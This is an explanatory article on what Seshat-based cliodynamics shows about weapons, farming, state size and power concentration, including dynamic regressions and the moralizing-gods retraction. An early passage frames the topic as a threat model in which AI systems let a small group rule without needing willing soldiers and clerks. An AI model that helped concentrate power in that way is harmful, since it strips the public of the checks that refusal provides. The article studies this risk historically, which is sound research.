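# What quantitative world history shows about transformative technologies and the concentration of power

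## What is measured and where the numbers come from

Quantitative world history uses statistics to study long-run social change. Researchers turn what archaeologists and historians know about past societies into tables of numbers, then use them to test general claims about why states grew, why some households became much richer than others and why governments fell. Some of these claims concern how often power became concentrated in fewer hands when a new technology, such as a weapon, crop or method of record-keeping, changed how people fought, farmed or governed.

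For more than a century, the usual view in archaeology and anthropology was that farming produced surpluses, surpluses fed larger populations, and larger populations required hierarchies in which a few people held both the power and the wealth. *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, 2026) traces this view to nineteenth-century evolutionary theories and argues that scholars mostly assumed these links instead of measuring them.

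People who study artificial intelligence (AI) have a practical reason to want the measurement. Rulers have always depended on large numbers of soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. Any of these people can refuse to cooperate, and the threat of refusal limits what a ruler can do. If AI systems came to do much of the same work, a small group in control of them might need far fewer willing helpers. Many new techniques in the past changed whom a ruler had to rely on, so anyone estimating the probability of such a scenario has some reason to find out how those cases ended, although none of them involved AI.

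### Four outcomes

"Power gathering in fewer hands" can refer to several different things, and a technology may change one of them while leaving the rest alone.

Size is the easiest feature of a state to measure. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) measures the size of polities, which are politically independent units ranging from self-governing villages to empires. It combines a polity's population, its territory and the population of its largest settlement into a single score called social scale. It first takes the logarithm of each measure, so that growth from ten thousand people to a hundred thousand counts as much as growth from one million to ten million. Otherwise a few giant empires would dominate the analysis, because the largest societies grew roughly a millionfold over the past 10,000 years.

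Wealth inequality is how unevenly households share what a society owns. Concentration of power is how far binding decisions rest with one person or a small group that others cannot check or remove. A state collapses when its central government breaks down, often with its territory splitting into smaller units.

A state's size and the concentration of power within it can change separately, as they did in Rome. Feinman and colleagues scored seven periods of Roman history and rated the Republic as relatively democratic, although by its last century it governed much of the Mediterranean coast. Rome was already enormous when the emperors replaced elected officeholders with appointed hereditary aristocrats and the imperial household took over public buildings. The collapse of an empire does not necessarily make power less concentrated, since the empire can break into a dozen kingdoms whose kings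 are each as unchecked as the emperor was.

Some published measures don't fit neatly into any one of these outcomes. Besides social scale, Turchin and colleagues track the number of levels in a polity's administrative, military and settlement hierarchies, and the sophistication of its government. The number of levels shows how many layers lie between a village and the capital, but not whether anyone can dismiss the ruler.

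### Invention, spread and effect

The relevant technologies are those that changed a basic activity across a whole society, widely enough that neighbouring societies had to respond. Iron qualifies because people used it to make better weapons and armour, axes that cleared forest for fields, and ploughshares that raised yields.

The date of an invention is a poor guide to its political consequences. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021), a study of military technology over almost 10,000 years, counts a technology as present only where a society used it at significant scale, whether people there invented it or copied it. Knowing about the technology is not enough. Mounted warfare, for example, began on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas and spread south into the belt of farming societies over many centuries. Chariots came first, then riding, light auxiliary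 cavalry, the hard saddle, armoured riders and stirrups. Heavy cavalry was a major branch of armies across Africa and Eurasia only between about 550 and 1400 CE.

A technology's effects come later still, and they can reach societies that never adopted it. A farming state within reach of mounted archers needed stronger walls even if it had no horsemen. A researcher who dates cavalry from the first riders and looks for political change in the following century will probably find none, because hardly anyone was fighting on horseback yet.

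### Cliodynamics and the Seshat databank

Much of the statistical work on these questions belongs to cliodynamics, a research programme that models historical change mathematically and tests the models on historical data. According to *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026), the ecologist Peter Turchin introduced the term in his 2003 book *Historical Dynamics*. Its predecessor, cliometrics, applied economic theory and statistics to the past from the 1960s and became a respected branch of economic history. Cliometricians mostly estimated static relationships, whereas Turchin wanted models of change over time, like those ecologists use for rising and falling populations.

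Many historians object that formal models of history understate contingency and discard the details that explain an event. Turchin replies that a population can be predictable even if its individuals are not, just as the laws of thermodynamics emerge from the chaotic motion of molecules. The analogy only partly holds, because a gas contains an astronomical number of molecules, while the historical record offers some hundreds of well-described polities, which traded with, copied and conquered one another.

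The programme's main source of data is the Seshat Global History Databank, which a team of social scientists and humanities scholars set up in 2011 (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues 2020, *An Introduction to Seshat*). Harvey Whitehouse and Pieter François, both of the University of Oxford, are among Turchin's co-authors on that paper and on later studies that use the data. The databank's codebook has over 1,500 variables. The 2020 public release is much narrower, with 47,400 coded values for 374 polities and 136 variables, from roughly 10,000 BCE to 1900 CE (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues 2020, *The Equinox2020 Seshat Data Release*). The current release is Polaris-2026, according to Seshat's *Data* page.

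To build the sample, the team divided the world into ten regions and chose three "natural geographic areas" in each, such as a river basin, a coastal plain or an island, typically about 100 by 100 kilometres. Centralised societies appeared early in one of the three, late in another and at an intermediate time in the third. For Europe these are Latium (the country around Rome), Iceland and the Paris Basin. Five later additions brought the total to 35. Each area's boundaries are fixed. Coders list the polities that held the area in chronological order, then describe each polity as a whole, including any territory outside the area. For Upper Egypt, these polities include the New Kingdom, the Kushite Empire from the south, the Persian Achaemenid Empire and Rome. Where an area held many small independent villages, coders describe one generic "quasi-polity" for all of them.

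This scheme yields variety, though *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* (2022) cautions that the sample leans towards relatively complex, settled societies. The team is now adding regions that neighbour the original 35 areas, according to Seshat's *How we work*, but the 2021 and 2022 studies of weapons and state size are based on the original 35.

Coders answer many specific questions about each polity rather than rating its complexity from 0 to 10. They enter a quantity where they can, and otherwise break a broad idea into features that were either present or absent. Military technology alone has 46 such features. At first outside scholars entered all the data, but the team decided that this wasted their expertise, as Turchin and colleagues explain in their introduction to the databank. Trained research assistants now do the first pass from published books and articles,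 and specialists in each society check the answers, settle the doubtful ones and fill gaps. Each value has a written explanation and references.

The codes can record uncertainty. Specialists disagree about whether Memphis, the largest city of Old Kingdom Egypt, had 30,000 or 50,000 inhabitants, so the entry includes both numbers. When a quantity is uncertain, coders enter a range that they think is about 90 per cent likely to contain the true value. If archaeologists have found iron smelting in the periods before and after a given period, but not in the period itself, coders enter "inferred present". If smelting began at some unknown point between 300 and 600 CE, they enter "either absent or present" for those centuries. This differs from "unknown", which only a specialist may enter.

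These distinctions matter because so many people use the same data. Of the 127 works on cliodynamics that Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos mapped, 38 engage with Seshat and 44 have Turchin as an author or co-author. A mistake in the databank, or in how analysts handle its gaps, can therefore affect a good part of the literature, as the 2021 retraction of a prominent Seshat study on moralizing gods showed.

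### What a century-long step can detect

Seshat's coders sample each area once a century, at 300 CE, 400 CE and so on, and leave out any polity that held the area only between two of those dates. Turchin and colleagues argue that this interval is short enough to catch meaningful change and long enough to keep successive entries from repeating each other. As a result, their list for Upper Egypt skips the years between the end of the last native dynasties in 343 BCE and the start of the Ptolemaic kingdom in 305 BCE, including Alexander the Great's conquest of Egypt in 332 BCE.

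*Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change*, a paper from January 2026, includes some of these short-lived polities in its analysis by assigning each one to the preceding century mark if that mark is within fifty years of the polity's start. This method cannot make the dates more precise.

A hundred-year step suits slow processes, such as the spread of iron, the growth of an empire over several generations, or a lasting form of government, but it works badly for coups. A general who seized power in 420 and lost it in 450 leaves no trace in the entries for 400 and 500. The order of events can also be lost. If a kingdom took up cavalry in 410 and doubled its territory by 480, both changes first appear in the entry for 500, and the entries alone cannot establish which came first. Coders do note changes within a polity's lifetime where the evidence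 allows, but the usual statistical analysis relates conditions at one century mark to the outcome at the next. Such an analysis will still pick up a rapid effect that lasted, but will miss one that reversed within a few decades.

### Other sources of numbers

Archaeologists use the floor area of ancient houses as a stand-in for household wealth. Feinman's Nautilus article *What archaeology reveals about the rise of all powerful rulers* mentions a comparison of houses at over a thousand sites. Anthropologists use family trees of related languages to work out which societies descended from common ancestors and how quickly their customs changed. *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates in different world regions* (Currie and Mace, 2014) applied methods of this kind to sub-Saharan Africa and to the islands of Southeast Asia and the Pacific. Feinman and colleagues used expert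 scoring, in which specialists answered the same mostly yes-or-no questions about each of forty cases. One question was whether the capital had an identifiable palace.

Data for the last two centuries come from country panels, which are tables that follow the same countries year by year. *Shared cultural ancestry predicts the global diffusion of democracy* uses three of them. Polity 5 starts in 1800 and scores governments from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic). Vanhanen's index covers electoral participation and competition from 1810, and Freedom House's survey covers rights and freedoms from 1972. The three agree well, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.89 (1 would be perfect agreement), but a result can depend a little on which one a researcher picks.

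### Gini coefficients, regressions and base rates

The Gini coefficient condenses inequality into one number, from 0, where every household has the same, towards 1, where a single household has everything. Take a hamlet of five houses with floor areas of 40, 40, 60, 80 and 180 square metres. The total is 400 and the average is 80. Now compare every house with every other. There are ten pairs, and the differences within them add up to 640. The coefficient is that sum divided by the number of houses times the total area:

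640 ÷ (5 × 400) = 0.32

If one household had owned all 400 square metres and the others none, the same calculation would give 0.8, the highest value the formula can produce for five households. Small samples therefore understate inequality unless the researcher corrects for their size. Floor area is also only a proxy, since it leaves out herds and fields and is weak evidence of who gives orders.

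Regression estimates how much one quantity tends to change when another does. If each past society is a point on a chart, with population along the bottom and an autocracy score up the side, the regression line is the one that comes closest to the points overall, and its slope is the estimate. With several predictors, regression estimates how much the outcome tends to change with each one while the others stay fixed, so a researcher can ask whether iron weapons mattered after allowing for farm yields.

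R-squared is the share of the variation in the outcome that the line accounts for. It ranges from 0, where the line predicts no better than the average, to 1, where every point lies on the line. Across their forty cases, Feinman and colleagues found an R-squared of 0.112 between population (on a logarithmic scale) and their autocracy index, so population accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation. Feinman's article in Nautilus, however, puts the share at around a quarter. For external financing, meaning income such as mines or war booty that rulers can monopolise without taxing the population broadly, the R-squared was 0.537. The link with population is weak, though it passes the usual test of statistical significance. If there were no real link, chance would produce one at least this strong about three times in a hundred. Even a high R-squared does not show the direction of cause, since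 rulers may become autocrats because they have their own mines, or may seize mines once they are autocrats.

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, and that set is the reference class. Suppose, with invented figures, that sixty states adopted a new weapon and that power passed to a smaller group within a century in fifteen of them, a base rate of 25 per cent. If ten of the sixty had elected councils, and power narrowed in five of those, the base rate for states with councils is 50 per cent, though it is based on far fewer cases. To tell whether the weapon had any effect, we also need to count states that never had it. If power narrowed in a quarter of those too, the weapon may have made no difference.

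A count of cases has to include the places where a technology arrived and politics went on as before, which are hard to count because they gave chroniclers less to write about. Seshat's 35 areas are also a poor basis for a simple tally, because the team chose them to be as varied as possible, so the mix of societies in them may not match the mix that existed.

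## Seshat regressions on weapons, farming and the size of states

In a 2022 study, Turchin and colleagues used Seshat's records of 373 societies, from all 35 areas, to compare seventeen explanations for the growth of states. Scholars had argued over most of these explanations for generations, but few had data that followed many societies through time, so those who favored irrigation or warfare as the explanation could each point to cases that supported their view.

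Two of the study's three outcomes are social scale and hierarchy. Social scale combines population, territory and the size of the largest settlement into one score. The team rescaled it to the range of the logarithm of population, so a score of 3 corresponds to a polity of about 1,000 people and a score of 6 to about a million. Hierarchy is the average number of levels in a polity's army, administration and settlements. The count includes the lowest level, such as private soldiers, so a society without any hierarchy scores 1.

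The remaining outcome, specialised government, adds up eleven yes-or-no features into a score from 0 to 1. Four of the features are whether the polity had full-time officers, soldiers, priests and bureaucrats. The other seven are whether it had government buildings, entrance examinations, promotion on merit, a formal legal code, judges, lawyers and courts. A chief who handles administration alongside his other duties does not count as a bureaucrat.

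### The seventeen explanations

Two of the explanations concern farming. Higher yields, measured in tonnes per hectare, could feed more soldiers and officials. The time since farming became common in a region might also matter, independently of yields, because people needed many generations to develop institutions that could hold a large society together.

Functionalist theories hold that states grew because large societies had problems that only a central authority could solve. The historian Karl Wittfogel thought the crucial problem was building and maintaining irrigation works. Other functionalists point to roads and storehouses, markets, money, cities, or the need to manage information. The Seshat team measured information systems with thirteen features, including writing, lists, calendars and several kinds of literature. A related idea is that size alone forces a society to create a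 government, because more than a few hundred people can't coordinate face to face.

Theories of internal conflict start from inequality. In some, a wealthy class builds a state to protect its position. In another, long chains of command give the people at the top the means and the motive to strengthen the state. Another emphasises cereals, which elites could seize and store more easily than yams or taro. The remaining domestic explanations are belief in gods who punish wrongdoing and the use of human sacrifice to frighten people into obedience.

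The last two explanations concern war between societies. The sociologist Charles Tilly summed up the European version as "War made the state and the state made war". Turchin's more general version, cultural multilevel selection, holds that competition between societies, above all warfare, eliminates those that are small or badly organised, and that deadlier weapons speed up this process. Turchin had argued since 2009 that cavalry led to the first very large empires, so the 2022 study, of which he was lead author, tested his own theory along with the others. In Complexity Science Hub's *Peter Turchin's new book*, he acknowledges that multilevel selection remains controversial.

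The team defined seventeen direct indicators of how destructive a society's wars were, but historians seldom knew their values. The team therefore used the variety and sophistication of a polity's military technology as a stand-in, reasoning that people acquire armour and build walls when their neighbours threaten them. Among the polities with good records of both, the correlation between military technology and the severity of war was above 0.9. The other war measure, the iron-cavalry variable, is 0 for a region with neither iron weapons nor mounted warfare, 1 for a region with one of them and 2 for a region with both.

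### How dynamic regression works

In the Seshat data, larger states have better weapons. Military technology alone accounts for 55 per cent of the variation in social scale in the same century, and for nearly 70 per cent of the variation in hierarchy and in specialised government. These figures cannot show whether weapons helped states grow or large states could afford more weapons.

Dynamic regression tries to separate the two by using time. It predicts a polity's condition at one century mark from its condition at the previous mark, together with the possible causes present at that earlier mark:

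next century's scale = constant + a × scale now + b × weapons now + c × farm yields now + … + error

Suppose two areas have equally large states in 300 CE, but only one of them has cavalry. If the area with cavalry has the larger state in 400 CE, and this is usually true across many such comparisons, the coefficient on cavalry will be positive. The equation controls for the size of the state in 300 CE, so the coefficient doesn't rise just because states that were already large stayed large. The approach goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the economist Clive Granger.

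Turchin and colleagues also tested for the influence of nearby areas, which they allowed to fade with distance, and of areas where people spoke the same or a related language. Without these controls, copying between neighbours might look like the effect of a weapon. They can also reverse the equation, with weapons as the outcome and state size as a possible cause. They call their causal conclusions provisional because an unmeasured factor could have come before both the weapons and the growth of states.

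Agricultural yields account for only 24 to 32 per cent of the variation in the three outcomes in the same century, much less than weapons do. But when the regression also includes warfare and the polity's current condition, higher yields in one century clearly predict larger and more complex polities in the next.

### Which explanations survived

Seventeen predictors, each either in or out of the equation, give 131,072 possible combinations. The team tried all of them except those in which a predictor was also part of the outcome, and ranked the results by the Akaike information criterion (AIC). An equation's AIC falls as it fits the data better and rises with each extra term, so lower is better. By the usual rule of thumb, an equation that scores more than 10 points above the best one has essentially no support.

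The best equations for all three outcomes contain the same four predictors:

| Predictor | Social scale | Hierarchy | Specialised government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron-cavalry variable | P < 0.000001 | P < 0.000001 | P < 0.000001 |
| Military technology | not significant | P < 0.01 | P < 0.01 |
| Farm yields | P < 0.05 | P < 0.01 | P < 0.01 |
| Time since farming began | P < 0.001 | P < 0.001 | not significant |

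The P value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the predictor had no real effect. A search through so many equations is bound to turn up some flukes, but a P value below one in a million is far lower than chance would normally produce with only seventeen predictors. Romain Wacziarg, an economist on the team, told UCLA Anderson Review (*Testing 17 Theories on the Development of Complex Civilizations*) that the importance of farming was already well understood and that the strength of military technology as a predictor was the bigger surprise.

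Irrigation, public works, markets, money and the size of the largest city do not appear in any of the best equations. Information systems appear in two and class division in one, but neither is statistically significant. Cereal farming and punishing gods each appear in one, also without significance, and their coefficients are negative where the theories predict positive ones. The cereal variable records only whether the main crop was a grain or a root, so it is a crude test of a theory about what rulers could tax.

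The team compared the war theories most carefully with the functionalist ones because Seshat's coders had put similar effort into both. The best equations that combined farming with functionalist predictors had AIC scores 23 to 63 points worse than the best equations overall, which is strong evidence against functionalism as measured in Seshat. The evidence against class conflict is weaker because the class variable has only three values (no classes, two classes, or three or more), so the analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

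The best equations have an R-squared of 0.89 to 0.92. Much of this fit comes from continuity, because a large state is usually still large a hundred years later. Without the autocorrelation terms, which account for the polity's previous condition, R-squared falls to 0.58 to 0.71. This lower range is a better guide to how much weapons and farming explain.

The team tested the equations on unfamiliar data by fitting them to nine of the ten world regions and predicting the tenth, then repeating this for every region. The predictions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in each outcome, so the pattern does not depend on any single part of the world. But this is a fairly easy test, because each prediction extends only one century ahead and starts from the polity's actual size.

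### A worked example

Turchin and colleagues publish their equation for social scale:

next scale = −0.24 + 1.2 × scale − 0.04 × scale² + 0.10 × yield + 0.00002 × years of farming + 0.16 × iron-cavalry + chance

The squared term slows growth, and it increases faster than scale itself, so beyond a certain size a polity stops expanding unless one of the other terms rises. The equation therefore has an equilibrium, where next century's scale equals this century's.

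Take an area that yields two tonnes per hectare and has had farming for 4,000 years. Yields contribute 0.20 and the years of farming 0.08. Setting next century's scale equal to this century's, leaving out chance and tidying up gives:

scale² − 5 × scale = 1 + 4 × iron-cavalry

With neither iron nor cavalry, the right-hand side is 1 and the resting level is about 5.2, or about 160,000 people. With both, the right-hand side is 9 and the resting level is about 6.4, or about 2.5 million people. The scale is logarithmic, so the difference of 1.2 means a roughly sixteenfold increase in the typical polity's population.

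The change takes centuries. If iron and cavalry arrive together, a polity's scale rises from 5.19 to 5.51 after one century, 5.76 after two, 5.94 after three and 6.08 after four, which is nearly three-quarters of the way to its new level. The first half of the rise takes about 2.2 centuries. Closer to the new level, the remaining gap halves about every 1.9 centuries.

In the same equation, moving the iron-cavalry variable from 0 to 2 adds 0.32 to the next century's scale. An equal increase would require yields to rise by 3.2 tonnes per hectare, which is about the whole range in the data, or some 16,000 more years of farming.

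These numbers are rough because the published coefficients are rounded. A coefficient given as 1.2 could be anything from 1.15 to 1.25. Across that range, the resting level without iron and cavalry moves from 4.0 (ten thousand people) to 6.4 (two and a half million). The increase due to iron and cavalry varies less, from elevenfold to twenty-sixfold. The equation is therefore much better at describing how far a new military technology shifted the size of states than at predicting the size of any particular state.

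The team ran a similar simulation and compared it with history. They averaged the scale of the three largest polities in the Seshat sample at each century mark. This average climbed in the third millennium BCE, stalled in the second, climbed again in the first and then fluctuated around a new level for some 1,500 years. Turchin and Gavrilets (2021), in *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution*, had already described this pattern as apparent stasis broken by rapid change. The simulated polities also jump to a higher level when iron and cavalry arrive, and then stay near it. The resemblance is encouraging, but some resemblance was almost certain because the team had estimated the equation from the same history.

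### How long growth took

Farming began long before large states formed. Turchin and colleagues looked at 88 regions of the world where farming was common by 500 BCE, and measured the time until the first macrostate, a state of at least 100,000 square kilometres. The most common gap was about two thousand years. In about twenty of the regions (23 per cent), no macrostate had formed by 1500 CE, when European expansion began to distort the comparison. Because the sample includes these regions, it gives a base rate: roughly three-quarters of the regions that took up farming early had a macrostate before 1500. Turchin and colleagues consider farming necessary for states of this size, but not sufficient.

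Military technology worked faster. In each major part of Eurasia, the first empires of around three million square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did. The gap between iron and such empires varied much more, so the authors suspect that horses mattered more than iron. The regression can't separate the two, because they spread through many of the same regions at about the same time. The authors also estimate a gap of 300 to 400 years between effective gunpowder weapons and the European colonial empires.

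The cavalry lag is less well supported than the farming lag. *The Pivot of History*, an essay in which Turchin restates the argument, lists only four regions: the Middle East, India, China and the Mediterranean. All four were within reach of the same steppe and influenced one another, so they amount to fewer than four independent cases.

The length of the lag also depends on what counts as the arrival of cavalry. Turchin, Currie and Turner (2016), in *Mapping the Spread of Mounted Warfare*, compiled the dates that the later studies use. They counted cavalry as present only where riders made up at least 5 per cent of an army, and they put the beginning of mounted warfare at about 1000 BCE. In their chronology, horse archers reached north-west China in the seventh or sixth century BCE, but Chinese states adopted cavalry only in the fourth. The first emperor unified China in 221 BCE, three or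 four centuries after the archers appeared but only about one century after Chinese states adopted cavalry.

There is a good argument for using the earlier date, which is that a state could grow in response to a weapon it hardly used. Turchin thinks that cavalry drove the growth of states in two ways. Armies in Iran and Mesopotamia quickly made cavalry their main striking force. China and Rome struggled to get enough horses, so they met the threat with infantry, and they needed enormous numbers of it because infantry is slow.

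### From bronze to gunpowder

Turchin and colleagues treat the cavalry revolution as one of a longer series of revolutions. Bronze-working spread through Africa and Eurasia from about 3000 BCE, and smiths began making swords and other hand-held weapons. The first macrostates, Old Kingdom Egypt and Akkad in Mesopotamia, followed.

Chariots came next. They required horse teams and archers with powerful composite bows, which encouraged soldiers to carry shields and wear helmets. The Hittite state in Anatolia and the Shang state in China were about ten times larger than their predecessors, and New Kingdom Egypt became the first state to exceed a million square kilometres. Most of these gains disappeared in the crisis at the end of the Bronze Age, when the size of Eurasia's largest state fell again.

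The chariot period fits the overall argument less neatly than the paper suggests. The paper's case history describes territories growing tenfold in the second millennium BCE, but its graph of social scale is flat for the same thousand years and shows no sign of a military revolution. Both can be accurate, because social scale also includes population and the size of the largest city, and the later collapse undid much of the growth.

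After cavalry produced empires of about three million square kilometres, the maximum size hardly changed for almost two thousand years, even though weapons and armour kept improving. Gunpowder, together with the sailing ships that carried it overseas, then produced larger empires. If this account is right, only a few technologies changed the size of states, and most improvements in weaponry did not.

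Hawaii is the quickest case of unification. Before James Cook's expedition arrived in 1778, at least four chiefdoms divided the islands, and the largest island repeatedly split and reunited. Western weapons soon became available, and the chief Kamehameha I used them to unite the archipelago into a single kingdom within his lifetime, a process that took centuries elsewhere. His rivals had little time to catch up, and the islands' small size and isolation must also have made unification easier.

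The Americas had no horses to ride until the Spanish brought them, so their arrival serves as a natural experiment. Horses spread from Mexico onto the Great Plains in the seventeenth century, and by the eighteenth the Comanche dominated the southern plains and were raiding deep into Mexico and Texas. Turchin sees a close parallel with the horse-riding confederations of Central Asia. He notes that the Comanche expanded even though Eurasian diseases kept killing them and they could maintain their numbers only by taking in people from other Native American groups. The United States overran them in the nineteenth century, so we cannot know how large or durable their state would otherwise have become.

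The pre-Columbian empires are harder to fit in. The Aztecs had good weapons, including bows, which reached the region around 1100, and broadswords edged with stone blades. Their capital, Tenochtitlan, had between 150,000 and 300,000 inhabitants, roughly as many as Naples, then the largest city under Habsburg rule. Yet they controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres, which Turchin and colleagues attribute to the need to move troops and supplies on foot. But the Incas built an empire on the Eurasian scale with neither iron nor cavalry. Turchin and colleagues note that the Andes had llamas to carry loads. In *Toward a New Universal History?*, the historian Walter Scheidel (2026) objects that llamas do little to explain so large and diverse an empire, and he accuses the 2022 study of papering over the problem.

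The Incas show that very large empires could arise by another route, but this is compatible with the regression, which estimates an average tendency and allows for exceptions. Turchin attributes the absence of very large empires in north-west Europe and Southeast Asia before 1500 to their distance from cavalry armies, but the effect of distance from the steppe is hard to separate from that of other differences, such as forests, islands and a tropical climate.

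Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, instead simulated farming states and steppe confederations in Africa and Eurasia over three thousand years. After setting rules for how states feed themselves, fight and break up, he let cavalry spread from the steppe and compared the simulated states with the real ones. He also switched off one mechanism at a time to see what each contributed. The model reproduced much of the growth in the number and size of states above 200,000 square kilometres. This supports the claim that cavalry could have had the proposed effect, though the support is not wholly independent because Bennett also worked on the 2021 and 2022 regressions. Independence is also limited in the wider literature, as six of the eight quantitative works on social complexity that Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos reviewed draw on Seshat.

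### What drove military technology

Weapons and state size could be linked because large, well-run states produced better weapons. In a 2021 study, Turchin and colleagues therefore made weapons the outcome variable. They grouped the 46 features into metals, projectiles, hand-held weapons, armour, transport animals and fortifications, combined these into one score, and tested what predicted the score a century later.

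One candidate came from economics. Michael Kremer and others had proposed that technology grows in proportion to both the number of people who might invent something and the stock of inventions they can build on:

dT/dt = k × N × T

Here T is the level of technology, N is the world's population and k is a constant. If the population doubles, inventions arrive twice as fast. The equation assumes that everyone can learn of everyone else's inventions, which was untrue for most of history. The team therefore added a measure of how connected an area was, based on its distance from the Silk Routes between eastern and western Eurasia.

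World population, closeness to the Silk Routes, and iron and cavalry all predicted military technology a century later. The technology of societies with related languages did too, presumably because people inherited weapons from a common predecessor or copied them more easily from a familiar culture. Farm yields had a weaker effect that did not hold in every check. The best equation has an R-squared of 0.96, or 0.72 without the terms for past technology.

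Iron and horses were themselves part of the military score, so the result could have been circular. The team repeated the analysis with a score that omitted metals and animals, and got essentially the same result. Better armour, projectiles and walls followed the spread of iron and horses. World population is harder to interpret because it has the same value for every area in a given century. It can help explain why weapons improved over time but not why one region was ahead of another. Anything else that grew worldwide over the same millennia might predict the trend about as well.

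The most important finding is that a polity's population, territory, hierarchy, government, infrastructure and information systems had no detectable effect on its later military technology. The researchers had expected all of these to help, since a large state has more resources and more specialists. Instead, a society's weapons depended mostly on which network of trade, contact and rivalry it belonged to. The researchers give the example of Arabia, where polities were still fairly small when they adopted much of the Eurasian set of weapons around 300 CE, as trade drew them closer to Rome and Persia. Arabia became the centre of an empire only with the rise of Islam, three centuries later.

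### Cause and effect

The 2021 result strengthens the 2022 one. If size did not lead to better weapons, the link between them is more likely to exist because weapons affected size, or because something else affected both. According to the 2022 paper, cavalry is the clearest case, since stateless people on the steppe invented mounted warfare, and it was invented only once. Farming states such as China had to go to great trouble just to get horses. The team found only one feedback, a weak effect of specialised government on farm yields.

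Their further claim that cavalry excludes reverse causation altogether is too strong. No empire caused the invention of riding, but empires did carry it to new places. In the 2016 chronology, the Mauryan Empire's expansion spread mounted warfare through most of India, the Han conquest took it to southern China and northern Vietnam, and Spanish conquerors brought it to much of the Americas. In such places, the large state either arrived with the horses or was there first and imported them.

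Dynamic regression offers some protection here, because if an area's size and its cavalry both jump at the same century mark, the jump does not count as a later effect of cavalry. But this protection depends on accurate dates, and some are very uncertain. Turchin and colleagues place the arrival of cavalry in the western Sahel in the first century CE by taking the midpoint of a six-century range, while the historian Robin Law put its arrival in West Africa about a thousand years later. The 2021 paper also says that future work must separate societies that adopted new weapons from those that a better-armed neighbour took over.

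On balance, there is good evidence that iron and cavalry helped to enlarge states in the belt of farming societies south of the Eurasian steppe. The timing fits, the statistical effect is large, and the Comanche case also supports it. Outside that belt there are fewer cases and more exceptions.

### Large states and their rulers

When states grow, power becomes more concentrated in the limited sense that there are fewer independent governments. If polities become sixteen times larger while the total population stays the same, there are about a sixteenth as many. Hawaii went from at least four sovereign rulers to one, Kamehameha. But none of the three outcomes measures whether his subordinates could restrain him.

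Hierarchy comes closest to measuring the concentration of power, because the 2022 study uses it to represent Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", the idea that power collects at the top of any long chain of command. The team tested only whether longer chains led to larger states and more specialised government, and found no such effect. They did not measure how much power the people at the top held, so they could not test Michels's law. The score for specialised government is equally ambiguous, because judges and a legal code may bind a ruler or serve him, and full-time soldiers can protect a council as well as a king. An autocracy and a republic with the same population, territory, offices and courts would receive identical scores.

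Turchin's theory leaves the question open. According to the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna research institute where he works, his 2025 book *The Great Holocene Transformation* argues that competition between societies produced both oppression and institutions that improved people's welfare. Neither is an outcome in these regressions. The 2021 paper lists as subjects for later research the effects of military technology on the distribution of wealth, the rights of citizens and the exploitation of one group by another.

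## Missing data, coding and causation in Seshat studies

Seshat's coders cannot answer every question about every polity, but a regression requires a number in every cell. The numbers analysts put in the empty cells can determine the result, as they did in a paper on religion that the databank's founders published in *Nature* in 2019 and retracted in 2021.

### The retraction over moralizing gods

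In *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, Whitehouse, François and colleagues tested the "Big Gods" hypothesis, which holds that people could live among large numbers of strangers only once they believed in gods who punish wrongdoing. If so, such beliefs should appear before large, complex societies do, but the paper reported the opposite order.

To run such a test, analysts turn the coders' words into numbers. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, describe the usual scale, on which "present" becomes 1, "inferred present" 0.9, "inferred absent" 0.1 and "absent" 0. The scale has no value for "unknown". Most of the relevant entries on moralizing gods were missing, and the 2019 analysis treated the missing entries as "absent". According to Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, Bret Beheim and colleagues noticed this and tried dropping the missing entries,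 then separately tried estimating them with a standard statistical method. The direction of the result reversed in both cases.

An invented region shows how recoding can do this:

| Year | Population | What people believed | Coders' entry | After recoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 CE | 5,000 | no punishing god | unknown | absent |
| 200 CE | 6,000 | punishing god | unknown | absent |
| 300 CE | 60,000 | punishing god | unknown | absent |
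| 400 CE | 80,000 | punishing god | present | present |

People believed in the god by 200 CE, and the population jumped a century later. In the recoded data, the god first appears in 400, a century after the jump. The error can only make belief appear later than it was, so adding more regions will not average it out. It is also likely to recur, because most evidence of belief comes from texts, and few small societies have writing.

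Both alternatives have flaws. Dropping the unknown entries leaves this region with one row, which can't show what came first. Estimating them relies on evidence from better-documented regions, which may have been different. The critics had a stake in the outcome too, since one of them, Joseph Henrich, had helped to develop the Big Gods hypothesis. Their reanalysis is strong evidence that the 2019 conclusion depended on the recoding, but much weaker evidence that belief in such gods came first.

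The Seshat team withdrew the paper but kept its conclusion. They published a new test in *Religion, Brain & Behavior*, then answered the scholars who commented on it. In *Big Gods and big science*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues agreed that some of the commentators' alternative measures were worth developing, but expected them to change little because they resembled the existing ones. In *Moralizing Supernatural Punishment and Reward*, Larson, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) replied to three more critiques of the 2019 article. They wrote that they had tested the idea that moralizing gods played a decisive part in the growth of complex societies, and had "found it wanting". The 2022 regressions support this conclusion, since belief in punishing gods did not significantly predict larger states. But similar measures can have the same gaps, so agreement among them does not resolve the problem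 that Beheim's team found.

This problem affects the studies of iron and cavalry less, because blades and horse bones survive in the ground and unwritten beliefs do not. Political institutions are often more like beliefs, since an assembly that met in the open air may leave nothing to dig up. A researcher who coded "unknown" as "no assembly" would make early societies look more autocratic than they were.

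### From prediction to cause

Even with complete data, researchers would still have to work out whether war made states larger. Galor (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation*, argues that long before major wars began, societies already differed in how readily their people cooperated. In this account, cohesive societies could raise armies more easily, so they fought more often, and they were also better at building large states. War and large states would then be correlated even if war did not make states larger.

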